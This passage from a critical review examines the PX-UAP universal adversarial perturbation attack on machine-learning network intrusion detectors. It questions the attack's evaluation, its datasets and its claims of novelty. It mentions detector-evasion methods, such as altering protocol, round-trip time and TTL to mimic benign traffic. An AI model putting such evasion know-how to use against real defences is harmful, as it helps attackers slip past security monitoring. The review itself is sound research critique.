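The attacker keeps whichever perturbation has the higher false negative rate, which guarantees an improvement at least on the training flows. The training set has about six million flows, so the chosen perturbation should also be the better one on similar test flows. But this rule makes any reweighting look useful. If random weights raised the false negative rate by 10 points in half the runs and lowered it by 10 in the rest, keeping the better perturbation would produce an average gain of 5 points. PX-UAP's reported gains of about 5% to 10% therefore need to be compared with the gains from random weights under the same rule.

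### What the wider results support

Zhang and colleagues can fairly reply that the attack works. It beat the correlation attack on three datasets and on detectors trained with three reinforcement-learning methods, with each attack at its best step size. Its perturbations still had some effect on detectors they weren't made for. Which part of the theory is right shouldn't matter to an attacker or to someone who only wants a stronger test for a detector.

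These results are weaker as evidence for the theory, partly because of the datasets. Flood and colleagues built a trivial attack on UNSW-NB15 that changes a flow's protocol, round-trip time and time-to-live value to resemble benign traffic. It used no gradients and fooled every model they tried, equalling or beating a published attack. They conclude that the dataset can't support worthwhile comparisons with that attack. Their attack may have changed features that Zhang and colleagues would leave alone, so its perfect score isn't directly comparable with the new attack's 78%. Flood and colleagues left NSL-KDD out of their study because it derives from data that researchers have long known to be faulty.

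Shortcuts in the data could also explain why one perturbation hides so many malicious flows. If a detector recognises most of these flows by the same few features, one perturbation that disturbs those features will hide most of the flows. Yan and colleagues tested LUCID, a published detector that uses relative packet times, the TCP window size and a protocol field. Its F1 score fell from 94.89% to below 50% when they altered or removed those features. Total backward packet size is nearly constant across the 2017 denial-of-service flows, and it is one of the five features that the new attack is allowed to change directly.

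Shortcuts would also explain the transfer between models, since detectors trained on the same data would probably learn the same ones. They might also explain why PX-UAP worked best with three selected features. Nobody has tested whether these detectors rely on shortcuts, and shortcuts alone wouldn't explain why the new attack beats the correlation attack, though the new attack's use of the label might.

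### Was it the first?

Zhang and colleagues say that they are the first to use PR in designing universal perturbations. They don't cite a 2022 method by Xu and Singh, whose abstract says it builds universal perturbations "using probabilistic robustness bounds". That attack samples changes to the perturbation to estimate a probability, which it uses to decide when to stop. This probability differs from $PR(x)$, which concerns noise around an input.

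They also write that no existing work builds a "distribution-level objective" into a universal attack. The sentence ends a passage on intrusion detection and may refer only to that field. It is wrong for universal attacks in general, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues required a minimum fooling rate over the data distribution in 2016, and Shafahi and colleagues, also missing from the references, maximised an average loss over inputs in 2018. Zhang and colleagues do seem to be the first to take the radius $k$ from work on training for PR and use its gradient to update a universal perturbation, which is a narrower claim.
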